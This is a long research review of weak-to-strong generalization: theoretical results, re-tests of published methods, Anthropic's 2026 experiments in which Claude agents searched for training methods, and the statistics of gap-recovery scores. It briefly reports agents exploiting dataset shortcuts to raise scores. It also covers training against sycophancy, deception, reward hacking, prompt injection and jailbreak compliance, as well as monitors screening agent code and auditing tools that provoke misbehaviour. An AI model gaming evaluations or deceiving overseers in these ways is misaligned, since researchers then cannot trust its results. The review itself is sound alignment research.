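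The text the student trained on included the responses that people had ranked worst, so it should not have revealed their preferences. But people or stronger models may have written some of the responses, so the student could have learned from text better than anything its supervisor could produce. The gain would then overstate what to expect when supervising a superhuman system.

These measurements suggest why a different technique worked best on each of OpenAI's tasks. On NLP tasks, the largest students could already answer correctly but copied their supervisors' errors, which the confidence loss prevents. On reward modelling, the students seem to have lacked a clear representation of the task, and training on the text made it clearer. On chess, naive finetuning worked only across small gaps between supervisor and student, so several small steps helped. This explanation fits the results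 but was devised after they were known, and Burns and colleagues still list the difference between NLP and reward modelling as unexplained.

Salience may partly come from the pretraining text, which very likely includes simple science questions like those in SciQ in some form. For the largest models, putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt did about as well as finetuning on many of the seven NLP tasks tested, which suggests that their knowledge was easy to elicit. Burns and colleagues expect exposure to similar questions during pretraining to help prompting more than finetuning, but had not yet tested this.

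Weak-to-strong generalization doesn't always depend on pretraining exposure to similar questions, because it also appeared when AlexNet supervised image models pretrained without category labels. Exposure could still affect how much a technique adds. If a student was pretrained on many similar questions, naive finetuning may already recover most of its ability, leaving little for a better method to add. The room for improvement would then vary between model families, since their pretraining text differs.

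EleutherAI's suggestion that plain training already draws out nearly everything the strong model knows is consistent with this. A PGR below 1 doesn't refute it, because the ceiling model was trained on true labels and may have learned new things from them. A technique that only draws out existing knowledge can't recover the part of the gap that comes from new knowledge.

The probe results for OpenAI's models are some evidence against the suggestion, since the finetuned students represented more than their answers showed. EleutherAI did not probe its student after finetuning, so it is unclear whether the same was true there.

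### Which examples the training data contains

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* that success depends on the overlap density, which is the share of training examples that contain both easy and hard patterns. Easy patterns are ones that both models can use, and hard patterns are ones that only the strong model can use.

Suppose a small model labeling film reviews understands words like "terrible" but not sarcasm. It correctly labels a sarcastic review that also contains "terrible". From that label, a larger model can learn that this kind of sarcasm goes with negative reviews, and apply this to sarcastic reviews with no obvious negative words. It can't learn this from those reviews directly because the small model's labels for them are close to guesses. The number of examples containing both the easy and the hard pattern, not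 the size of the whole dataset, therefore limits how well the larger model learns the hard one.

Nobody labels examples as easy or hard, so Shin and colleagues estimate the overlap in two steps, neither of which uses true labels for the student's training data:

1. They sort the examples by the weak model's confidence and look for the point where it changes most sharply. Examples below that point count as having only hard patterns.
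2. They compare the activations for each remaining example with those for the hard-only examples. Examples that closely resemble at least one hard-only example count as overlap, and the rest count as having only easy patterns.

Researchers tested how overlap examples affect the gain on 19 of EleutherAI's datasets, using the same Qwen and Llama models. For each dataset, they held the number of training examples fixed and varied the share of detected overlap examples from 0% to 100%. The student's advantage over its supervisor generally grew with that share. With too little overlap, the student could do worse than its supervisor, and with a lot, it approached the strong ceiling.

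The students in this experiment were probes on the strong model's activations, not finetuned models. Shin and colleagues justify this by noting that the two often gave similar results in OpenAI's study. But EleutherAI found large differences between probes and finetuned students on most of the same datasets, so the relationship may be weaker for finetuning.

The detected overlap density ranged from about 13% on PAWS, a test of recognising paraphrases, to 77% on Amazon product reviews. This variation may explain why results differ so much between datasets even for a single model pair.

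Shin and colleagues also used overlap density to choose training data. They split each dataset into two sources, one with 90% overlap examples and one with 10%, and ran an algorithm that did not know which was which. In each of 25 rounds, the algorithm drew a batch from the source with the higher score:

score = share of overlap examples detected so far + √(2 ln 25 / number of times chosen)

The second term favours sources that the algorithm has rarely tried, so an unlucky first batch doesn't rule a source out. On average over 20 runs, choosing sources this way gave better students than choosing at random on datasets such as Amazon reviews and DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues. Shin and colleagues say the method will fail when a dataset contains very few overlap examples or when the detector is too noisy to find them.

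In the simulations, mistaking hard-only examples for overlap examples was harmful because it added examples with nearly random labels. Mistaking easy-only examples for overlap did little harm at low error rates, but at rates of 30% or more it led the student to rely too heavily on the easy patterns.

The data selection test is easier than the choice a researcher would usually face. The same detector built the two sources and later chose between them, and the contrast of 90% to 10% is far sharper than usual. The results show that the detector picks up something useful, but not that it could rank ordinary datasets.

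Overlap density may also help explain why filtering by the supervisor's confidence often gains little. The filter should help by removing hard-only examples with unreliable labels. But it keeps easy-only examples, which taught the student nothing about hard patterns in the simulations, and a strict filter could also discard many overlap examples.

Overlap density seems much less useful for explaining when the confidence loss helps. The density was similar on SciQ (46%), CosmosQA (48%) and BoolQ (50%), but when GPT-2 supervised Qwen 14B, the loss helped on the first two and hurt on BoolQ. This comparison is rough because the densities come from another model pair. However, Shin and colleagues found that overlap examples detected with one type of model were also useful for training another, which suggests that the density depends at least partly on the data.

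### What relabelling can achieve in theory

Relabelling can also mean having the pretrained strong model rewrite the weak labels before finetuning. The model sees a question with its weak answer, or with several other weakly answered questions, and writes a new answer. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, in their mathematical model, this method leaves an error that no amount of data removes.

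Their model treats a language model's answers as a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as a pirate's way of talking and a plain way of talking. It makes four main assumptions:

- The strong model can already produce the right answers for every concept. Aligning it only means changing how often it uses each one.
- The weak labels follow the right mix of concepts, but the answers within each concept are flawed.
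- Nobody observes which concept produced an answer.
- The probability distributions have a known mathematical form with unknown parameters.

When the strong model reads a weak answer, it has to infer which concept people want. The mix of concepts in its new answers is then:

new share of concept k = sum over all concepts j of (right share of j) × (probability that the model infers k when the concept is j)

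Suppose users want only pirate answers and the model infers this correctly 85% of the time. Then 15% of the new answers will be in the plain style, however many questions the model relabels. The new labels are perfect only if the model never confuses the concepts.

In one version of the theory, the share of wrong concepts shrinks exponentially as the weak answers for different concepts become easier to tell apart. Relabelling should therefore work best when the supervisor's answers clearly indicate the task, even if some are wrong, and worst when the supervisor's flaws make its answers resemble those for a different task.

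For naive finetuning, the proof covers only tasks with a numerical answer. The student ends up with a compromise between its biased pretrained behaviour and the biased weak labels, so an error remains here too. Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge that other theorists have proved, under different assumptions, that naive finetuning can succeed, so their result does not establish a limit for every real task.

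They also construct a procedure that avoids the permanent error. It uses the strong model to estimate what each concept's answers look like, uses the weak labels to estimate the right mix of concepts, and combines the two. The procedure is idealised, and they don't expect it to be practical for tasks like mathematical reasoning.

In a small test of a simplified version of the procedure, the researchers grouped GPT-4o mini's answers by style, found the group closest to the weak answers and finetuned the model on that group. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy. Ordinary training on weak labels made the model less accurate, while relabelling kept its accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona. The test suits the procedure well because the strong model's answers already included the desired style as a separate group.

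The theorem concerns how far a student falls short of its ceiling, which is what it could do with true labels. It is therefore consistent with relabelling beating naive finetuning, since relabelling can improve a student and still leave it below that ceiling.

### Pretraining and feature elicitation in theory

Two papers from 2026 examine how a student's pretraining affects what it can learn from weak labels. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) represent the student, the supervisor and the truth as directions in a high-dimensional space. Pretraining starts the student in the direction along which the data vary most. They also assume that the task is hard to learn from scratch, that the starting direction is fairly close to the truth, and that the supervisor's bias isn't too large.

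A student with a random starting point fails in this model even with true labels. A student that starts close enough to the truth satisfies a limit of this form:

expected squared distance from the truth ≤ w × starting distance + (1 − w) × (7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²)

The weight w starts at 1 and falls with each training step. As w falls, the limit moves from the starting distance towards a floor, given by the expression in the last brackets. δ is the scaled learning rate, G measures the noise in training, μ is how strongly the true task pulls the student towards the right answer, and φ is how far the weak labels bias that pull.

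Training noise and the supervisor's bias both contribute to the floor. Halving the bias cuts its contribution to a quarter, but this helps little if most of the floor comes from noise. Cleaner labels would therefore help more in some setups than in others, although the paper doesn't test any ways of cleaning them. The limit on how far from the truth a student can start is also cautious. For three example functions, it guarantees success only for students that start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, while students in the simulations could start up to about 50 degrees away and still succeed.

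The same researchers then trained students from 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different stages of pretraining, on helpfulness and harmlessness labels from 1-billion-parameter supervisors. Students from the earliest Pythia checkpoints did not beat their supervisor. Later ones improved until their accuracy levelled off and fluctuated. If scores fluctuate between checkpoints of the same model, a small gain measured on one released model could partly depend on when its developers stopped pretraining.

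A linear probe's accuracy at separating the answers predicted student accuracy better than pretraining loss did. On the harmlessness data, it explained about 90% of the variation in accuracy between Pythia students (R² ≈ 0.90). But the students were themselves simple classifiers on top of frozen activations, so much of this correlation may come from the experiment's design, and probes may not predict the results of full finetuning as well.

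Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask how training could draw out one ability without damaging others. Their student is a two-layer neural network with a separate group of neurons for each task. The network must find a direction for each task. To represent latent knowledge, they assume that pretraining has narrowed the search to a subspace of s dimensions but hasn't identified the direction.

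They prove that a supervisor specialised in one task can teach the student its direction with roughly s^1.5 training examples, regardless of the much larger number of input dimensions. Neurons for other tasks keep their directions if those tasks have sufficiently more neurons than the target task. By contrast, ordinary finetuning on true labels makes the student forget tasks that resemble the target.

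In a simulation with two tasks, the successful target neurons reached an alignment of about 0.95 (1 is perfect) with the right direction after 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, while neurons for the other task stayed near 1.0. In training on true labels, the target neurons had still not settled after 20 million steps, and neurons for the other task had turned most of the way towards the target direction.

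The weak-to-strong student trained on transformed labels and on inputs concentrated on the target task, whereas the student given true labels trained on inputs from the whole space, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using weak labels. In the theorem, the student's error in finding the target direction can't fall below the supervisor's. Its advantage is that it keeps its other abilities, which is different from achieving a high PGR.

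Awano and Suzuki's analysis offers a reason why training on task text helped with reward modelling. The student's accuracy is limited partly by the share of training inputs unrelated to the target task, and they suggest that the extra text training reduces this share. By that reasoning, the text training should help much less when the supervisor's errors are the main limit. They warn that it could also pull neurons for other tasks towards the target and weaken the protection against forgetting. They test neither prediction on real language models, and their proof covers only the network's first layer.

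### Can anyone predict a gain without true labels?

Burns and colleagues left open whether researchers can estimate a student's errors without any labels. Several of the measurements above, including probe accuracy and the accuracy peak that reveals overfitting, cannot serve as predictors because they require true labels. Held-out weak labels are a poor substitute because a student that copies more of their errors can score better on them, so stopping training based on weak labels misses the accuracy peak.

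Disagreement between student and supervisor can be measured without true labels. According to Shin and colleagues, theoretical work by Moses Charikar and others suggests that it predicts how well a student generalizes. But if the two give different answers on 10% of the test questions, the student could be anywhere from 10 points more accurate than the supervisor to 10 points less accurate, depending on which is right on those questions.

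A technique can't raise accuracy by more than the share of the naive student's answers it changes, because two students that give the same answer are both right or both wrong. If it changes only 2% of the answers, accuracy can rise by at most two points. A researcher could measure this share in a new setup before collecting any true labels, and rule out a large gain if the share is small. The check can't show whether the changes were for the better.

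Overlap density is the only other measure here that researchers have tested for making decisions without true labels. It predicts, with exceptions, which data will produce a good student. No one has tested whether it also predicts which technique will improve that student, and the nearly equal densities on SciQ, CosmosQA and BoolQ give little reason to expect that it does.

The remaining option is to try the technique on a similar dataset that has true labels. For the confidence loss, results on the preference datasets of Le and colleagues suggest that this is barely better than chance at predicting whether the technique will help on the target dataset.

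## Do methods found by AI agents carry over to new data and models?

Anthropic has run two experiments in which AI agents searched for training methods and researchers then tried the best ones on new data or models. In April 2026, the agents' best weak-to-strong method carried over well to maths and partly to code, but another of their methods gave no measurable gain on one of Anthropic's production models. In August 2026, agent-found methods for reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour held up on new tests and on larger models. However, the August task had no weak supervisor, and a method passed the transfer tests if it beat an untrained model.

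### The April 2026 experiment

Wen and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models. Each copy worked as an agent that could write code, train models, analyse the results and choose what to try next. The agents worked in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) but shared findings on a forum and code in a common store.

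Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student. They chose this pair because the gap between the models is large, the supervisor does better than guessing, and a finetuning run takes less than two hours. The task was to predict which of two chatbot responses is better. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test data combined held-out examples from both with examples from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so it also covered unfamiliar data.

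The sandboxes contained no true labels for the student's training data or the test set. To score an idea, an agent sent its test predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. The agents could do this as often as they liked, so the best of their many scores is partly due to luck.

After five days, 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. According to Anthropic's news post on the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it helped to give each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Agents without these hints soon settled on similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the best result from published methods.

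### What the published methods achieved

For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

- training on the weak labels
- training only on the weak labels the supervisor was confident about
- unsupervised elicitation, which starts from the strong model's own zero-shot answers (its answers before any training on the task)
- critic training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach the strong model to write critiques that help the weak model judge

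They also tried prompting the strong model without any training, using a prompt Anthropic had refined for its own pretrained models. The best PGR on chat preferences was 0.23. Most of the five baselines scored around 0.2 on chat preferences and on two further tasks, judging whether maths solutions are correct and judging whether code is correct.

These baselines effectively re-test published methods on newer models and three new tasks. On chat preferences, the result agrees with the low PGRs in OpenAI's original reward-modelling experiments. On maths and code, PGR was well below what OpenAI's largest students often reached on NLP tasks. Wen and colleagues deliberately made their datasets hard. For example, they checked that a model couldn't solve them by remembering its pretraining text, and they balanced correct and incorrect code at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't use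 difficulty to guess the answer.

The more elaborate methods don't seem to have beaten basic weak-to-strong training on chat preferences, because the charts use the same grey marker for the strongest human-tuned baseline and for an implementation of Burns and colleagues' method. The baselines got seven days of tuning, more than most baselines get, so too little tuning is unlikely to explain their low scores. But the list of baselines covers only a few of the published techniques. It leaves out bootstrapping and reverse KL, and also the confidence loss unless the researchers included it in their version of basic training.

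### What the agents found

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods. None of them is the one that reached 0.97, which they don't identify.

| Method | PGR on chat preferences | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Weights the training examples with a probe that needs no labels, then makes random changes to the student and moves towards those that make its answers more confident and consistent |
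| EM posterior | 0.78 | Estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines it with the strong model's own opinion |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's activations |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Trains on the most confident half of the weak labels, then on all of them at half the learning rate |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Relabels each example with a student that did not train on it, then softens the labels of the examples that are hardest to learn |

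Most of the techniques in the agents' methods are familiar, and several did badly in earlier re-tests. For example, the agents' overlap-density method chooses training examples with a logistic regression probe and nearest neighbours, much as EleutherAI did when its filters failed to beat ordinary weak-to-strong training. The agents' version removes half of the data instead of 10%, combines four signals and was found through a search that used feedback from the test set. Any of these differences could explain the better score, as could the different task. Unless the same method is tested on EleutherAI's datasets, it is unclear whether the agents improved the technique or fitted it to one dataset.

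### The EM posterior method, step by step

Wen and colleagues also tried the EM posterior method on a production model. The method treats the true answer as unknown and estimates it from two flawed sources, the weak label and the strong model's own prediction. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical procedure that alternates between estimating hidden quantities (here, the true answers) and refitting a model to those estimates.

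1. Before any training, the agents' code asks the strong model which of the two responses, A or B, is better. It uses several wordings and presents the responses in both orders. Three wordings and two orders give six margins, where a margin is the log-probability of A minus the log-probability of B. The margins provide a prior, the probability that A is better before anyone looks at the weak label.
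2. The code describes each example by four features: the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary between wordings, and whether the two models agree.
3. From these features, it estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each example. This takes two numbers. T is the probability that the supervisor picks A when A is right, and F is the probability that it picks A when B is right.
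4. It combines the prior and the weak label with Bayes' rule to get a new label, the posterior. It then sharpens the posterior where it is confident and softens it where it isn't.
5. It finetunes the student on the new labels, uses the student's predictions to re-estimate T and F, and recalculates the labels. It does this twice.

Only the finetuned student takes the test. When the weak label is A, the formula in the fourth step is:

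posterior for A = (prior × T) / (prior × T + (1 − prior) × F)

When the weak label is B, 1 − T and 1 − F replace T and F.

Suppose the supervisor picks A, but the strong model gives A a prior of only 0.3. If the supervisor is reliable on examples like this one, with T = 0.9 and F = 0.2, the posterior for A is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, which favors the weak label. If the supervisor is close to guessing, with T = 0.6 and F = 0.5, the posterior is about 0.34, which favors the strong model's answer. Unlike the confidence loss, the method can therefore weigh the two models differently on each example.

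The code estimates T and F without true labels. It models the probability that the supervisor picks A on an example as prior × T + (1 − prior) × F, and searches for the values of T and F that make the actual weak labels most likely. For instance, if the supervisor often picks A where the strong model firmly prefers B, the code can fit these labels by raising F for such examples.

The method therefore depends on the strong model's predictions before training. When both models make the same mistake, the posterior becomes more confident in it. With a prior of 0.7 for the wrong answer and a weak label that agrees, T = 0.9 and F = 0.2 give a posterior of 0.91. When the strong model favors neither answer, the prior is 0.5, and the posterior for the weak label is above 0.5 whenever T is greater than F. The correction can then change a label's certainty, but it can't reverse the label unless the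 supervisor is worse than guessing.

### Transfer to maths and code

To test whether the agents' ideas would generalize, the researchers took two methods found on chat preferences and applied them to the maths and code tasks. They could retune the settings but not add or remove any part of a method. The student and supervisor stayed the same.

| | Chat preferences | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
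| Best agent-found method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | Not stated | 0.75 | Made results worse |
| Best human-tuned baseline | 0.23 | Not stated | About half of 0.47 |

The best method did far better than the baselines on both new tasks, which few of the published techniques in earlier sections can match. Its lead over the best human-tuned baseline was much smaller on code (roughly 0.24) than on chat preferences (0.74).

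The second method depends on the answers the strong student gives before any training. Wen and colleagues say it failed because these answers are far less reliable for code than for maths. Their description would fit the EM posterior method, but they don't name the two methods they transferred.

Retuning makes these tests easier than they would be in practice. Wen and colleagues don't explain how they chose the new settings, but choosing them by PGR would have required true labels. The tests also cover only one model pair, so they don't show whether either method would work with a Llama student or a different supervisor.

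Wen and colleagues reserved maths and code for testing transfer because the agents were good at solving those two tasks without the weak supervisor. The agents exploited shortcuts in the datasets, and some of these shortcuts also worked on the out-of-distribution test. A high score on unfamiliar examples of the same task is therefore weaker evidence that a method transfers than a high score on a new task. The researchers recommend testing agent-found methods on entirely new datasets.

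### The test on Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The data compared the helpfulness of chatbot responses, as in the agents' own task, but the model was very different from the small Qwen student. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method was tested in production. In the news post, Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method. In the technical post, Wen and colleagues call it one of the top-performing ideas and identify it as the EM posterior method, whose PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences was well below 0.97. If the technical post is right, the null result came from a weaker method, and nobody has reported a production test of the one that did best on all three tasks.

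Wen and colleagues trace the failure to the first step of the method. When they asked the pretrained model to choose between two production responses, its margins were too small to correct many labels. The formula shows that the method can do little unless these margins are large. Similarly, the second method failed on code because the strong model's untrained answers were unreliable.

They suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, and that the method itself may still work at this scale. They asked only for a one-token answer, A or B, without letting the model reason first or comparing the probabilities it gives to the full text of each response. This explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it.

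The production test changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so it can't show which change mattered. It does suggest that anyone reusing the method can check the size of the margins first, since this can be done before training and without true labels. Small margins make a large gain unlikely, though large ones would not guarantee any gain, since the strong model could be confidently wrong.

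### The August 2026 experiment

Agent-found methods transferred more consistently in a later experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten known faults in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults include sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination, and compliance with jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests).

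Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score. Separate monitoring models read each method's code before training and rejected any that used benchmark data or answers from a stronger model. For each fault, the score combined three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, it measured the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

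share closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (perfect score − untrained model's score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls sharply if a method does badly on even one benchmark. For example, hypothetical shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.62 but a geometric mean of 0.34. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

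The winning method for sycophancy, unlike weak-to-strong training, uses no labels from a weaker model. It pushes the model's activations away from the direction associated with sycophancy, then trains the model to imitate this adjusted version of itself. In restricted searches on the same fault, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary finetuning with a free choice of data closed only 4.5% of the gap. Allowing the model to learn from a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%, and removing the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. They ran each search only once, so the smaller differences could be chance.

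### Transfer in the August experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on three kinds of new material. For each fault, they held out one benchmark that the agents never saw or heard of. The top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten faults.

The researchers then took the leading method with the best held-out score and ran it on a larger model. The larger models had 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters, and the improvement carried over in every case. Four of the ten tests also changed the model family, for instance from Llama 3B to Phi 14B. These tests used the same held-out benchmark that the researchers had used to choose the method, so they don't show whether the improvement carries over to new data.

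The third check was Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another over several turns. The selected methods did better than the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length. This is the cleanest of the three checks because the researchers did not use Petri scores to choose the methods.

The held-out benchmarks differ in how far they are from the ones the AI agents optimised. The one for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes) tests the model in a new situation, as an agent that uses tools. The one for power seeking uses unseen games from a benchmark the AI agents were already optimising. The researchers chose held-out benchmarks that all test the same mechanism as the AI agents' benchmarks, because they did not expect, for example, a fix for lying under pressure to stop a model from lying when instructed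 to.

Two further experiments show how much transfer depended on the setup. Chen and colleagues first had agents optimise a single benchmark. A method for prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the held-out test. On two other tests from the agents' usual set, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% on the other. The researchers then ran three larger searches on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods' average effect on the three unseen benchmarks was close to zero.

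The paper's main text concludes that optimising one benchmark doesn't give a generalizable result. Given the held-out gain of 69.4%, "doesn't reliably give" would be more accurate. In practice, nobody could have known beforehand which unseen benchmark would improve.

The second experiment used the Petri audit, in which lower scores are safer, to compare methods from different places on the leaderboard. For prompt injection, a method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered the risk score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the top method lowered it to 2.1. For deception, the top method scored 5.7, no better than the middle method's 5.4. The later part of the search therefore raised the benchmark scores without much effect on the audit scores, at least for these two faults. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per fault are too few to establish the pattern, and that small models may have little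 room for further improvement.

A revised version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* makes more modest claims than the first. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The new abstract adds "largely" to its description of the methods as preserving general capability.

### Why the August methods transferred more easily

| | April: Wen and colleagues | August: Chen and colleagues |
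|---|---|---|
| Agents | Nine, Claude Opus 4.6 | Five per fault, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Guide to the right behaviour | Error-prone labels from a weak supervisor | A description of the fault, public data and the model's own outputs |
| What the agents optimised | PGR on one chat-preference task | Three to five benchmarks at once |
| Comparison for the transfer tests | Best human-tuned method | Untrained model |
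| New data | One method held on maths and partly on code; another failed on code | Better than the comparison for all ten faults |
| New models | Claude Sonnet 4, gain within noise | 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, gain kept for all ten faults |

The choice of comparison may matter most. In the August transfer tests, a method succeeded if it made the model better than no treatment did. The equivalent in a weak-to-strong experiment would be a student that outperforms its untrained self, which naive finetuning usually achieves. The April tests were harder because they compared each method with other methods.

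Chen and colleagues compared the agents with people, but on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and the best agent method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which people made proposals. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception on average over several runs, and the human proposals closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault.

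The August task also gave the agents clearer guidance. People can recognise sycophancy, so someone who wants to reduce it can define it and generate good examples. In a weak-to-strong problem, the main obstacle is errors in the labels, and a method may succeed by exploiting a quirk of one supervisor's errors or one student's knowledge that the next model pair may not share. The August agents also had to satisfy several benchmarks at once, so they had less to gain from exploiting a quirk of any one of them. After the April experiment, Wen and colleagues had similarly recommended that agents search over several domains and datasets.

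The production-scale part of the August work did not test transfer, because agents searched directly on the large model. Chen and colleagues had agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 search for training data that would improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, the agents closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Searching on the large model may be the better way to use agents if the budget allows it. Wen and colleagues expect some methods found on small models to do worse on large ones than methods the agents would find there.

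### Evidence from outside Anthropic

No outside group appears to have published a re-run of either experiment, although Anthropic released code and data for both. The transfer results for weak-to-strong methods found by AI agents therefore all come from the team that ran the search.

*Beneath the Diff* (2026) examines another kind of automated search, a loop in which an AI system repeatedly edits its own research code to raise a score. On four tasks, only 38% to 49% of the claimed gain showed up on a held-out evaluation. Existing techniques for keeping the system's ideas diverse raised the average share from about 43% to about 58%, but lowered the score inside the loop on two tasks. The held-out evaluation used the same task as the loop, so the loss could be larger when the task or model changes.

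*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports a more favourable example. An automated system called Arbor improved the software that lets a language model search the web for answers, using feedback only from BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions. Accuracy on held-out BrowseComp questions rose from 45.3% to 67.7%. The researchers then ran the software unchanged on two benchmarks that Arbor had not used to improve it. Accuracy rose from 25.5% to 31.5% on one and from 61.0% to 69.0% on the other, though the second gain is about as large as the stated uncertainty of roughly seven points. The improvement carried over, but the gains of 6 and 8 points were about a third of the 22-point gain on BrowseComp.

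## How much does a gain in a single setup prove?

A gain in a single setup can show that a technique is able to work. It is much weaker evidence of how large the gain really is, or of whether the technique will help with other data and models. One reason is that PGR can make a tiny difference in accuracy look large. Another is that researchers tend to publish the best of many attempts, and the best score is usually partly due to luck.

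### How PGR magnifies small differences

When two students share a supervisor and a ceiling, their PGRs differ by:

difference in PGR = difference in student scores / (ceiling score − weak score)

A technique that adds one percentage point to the student's accuracy raises performance gap recovered (PGR) by 0.1 if the gap between supervisor and ceiling is ten points, and by 0.5 if the gap is two points. On a test with 1,000 questions, one point is ten more correct answers.

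Chance can easily produce a difference of that size. Suppose two students are equally good at a yes-or-no task but disagree on 100 of the 1,000 questions. Exactly one of them is right on each of those 100, so which one is right works like a coin toss. The difference in their number of correct answers then has a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of √100 = 10 answers, or one percentage point. That equals 0.1 in PGR with a ten-point gap and 0.5 with a two-point gap.

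Errors in the ceiling score also affect PGR, because the ceiling is in the denominator. If the supervisor scores 0.70, the student 0.71 and the ceiling model 0.72, PGR is 0.5. A ceiling run that scores one point too high lowers PGR to 0.33, and one that scores a point too low raises it to 1. These two PGRs average 0.67, even though the two ceiling scores average the correct 0.72. With a student at 0.75 and a ceiling at 0.80, the same errors give PGRs of 0.45 and 0.56, which average almost exactly the correct 0.5. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, it is therefore safer to average the scores over several runs before calculating PGR.

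Small gaps between supervisor and ceiling can also distort the average PGR over datasets. Suppose a technique gains one point of accuracy on nine datasets with ten-point gaps and loses one point on a tenth dataset with a two-point gap. The average gain in accuracy is 0.8 points, but the average gain in PGR is only 0.04, because the loss of 0.5 cancels more than half of the 0.9 gained on the other nine datasets. Burns and colleagues report the median PGR across their NLP datasets, which limits the influence of any one dataset. Counting the datasets on which a technique wins also avoids the problem, because the student with higher accuracy also has higher PGR whenever the ceiling is above the supervisor.

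### Sixteen wins out of 21

In EleutherAI's test, the confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but neither published significance test reached the 5% level. EleutherAI did not publish a sign test, which uses only the number of wins, but we calculated one and got a one-sided p-value of about .013.

The calculation assumes that the loss has no real effect, so each dataset is a coin toss. Of the 2²¹ = 2,097,152 possible sequences of wins and losses on 21 datasets, 27,896 contain 16 or more wins, which gives a probability of 0.0133.

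Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, lists 15 wins out of 21 as the threshold for significance at the 5% level. He labels the threshold two-tailed, but 15 wins are significant only on a one-tailed test (p = .039). On a two-tailed test, which also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, 15 wins give p = .078, and significance requires 16 (p = .027).

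The three p-values differ because the tests use different information.

| Test | Information it uses | What a low p-value supports | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Which loss won on each dataset | The confidence loss wins on more than half of such datasets | .013 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Which loss won, and how the differences rank by size | Gains outweigh losses when ranked by size | .079 |
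| Paired t-test | The actual size of every difference | The average gain is above zero | .135 |

Many small wins and a few large losses would produce this pattern. In an invented example, a technique gains one point on each of 16 datasets and loses one point on each of the other five. The t-test gives a p-value of about .006, which rises to about .16 if the five losses are two points each. If they are 3.2 points each, the average gain is zero. The sign test gives .013 in all three cases.

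The published p-values suggest that something like this happened. The Wilcoxon test ranks the 21 differences by size, from 1 (smallest) to 21 (largest), and adds up the ranks of the datasets where the confidence loss hurt. With five such datasets and no ties, a p-value of .079 corresponds to a sum of about 75, or an average rank of 15. If those five differences had been of typical size, their average rank would have been 11 and the p-value about .02. The differences therefore tended to be larger where the confidence loss hurt than where it helped. The t-test result also implies that the average gain was only about a quarter of the standard deviation of the gains across datasets.

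Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon test over the t-test for comparing two methods across many datasets. The t-test treats a one-point gain as equally important on every dataset, assumes normally distributed differences when there are fewer than about 30 datasets, and can be distorted by a few extreme results. PGR would make the last problem worse, because datasets with small gaps produce extreme values. EleutherAI does not state whether it tested differences in PGR or in ROC AUC.

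The sign test has no such problems with size, but Demšar considers it much weaker than the Wilcoxon test. It gives the lower p-value here only because it ignores how large the accuracy losses were. That would be fine for judging whether the confidence loss will probably help on one more dataset of this kind, but misleading for estimating how much accuracy to expect on average.

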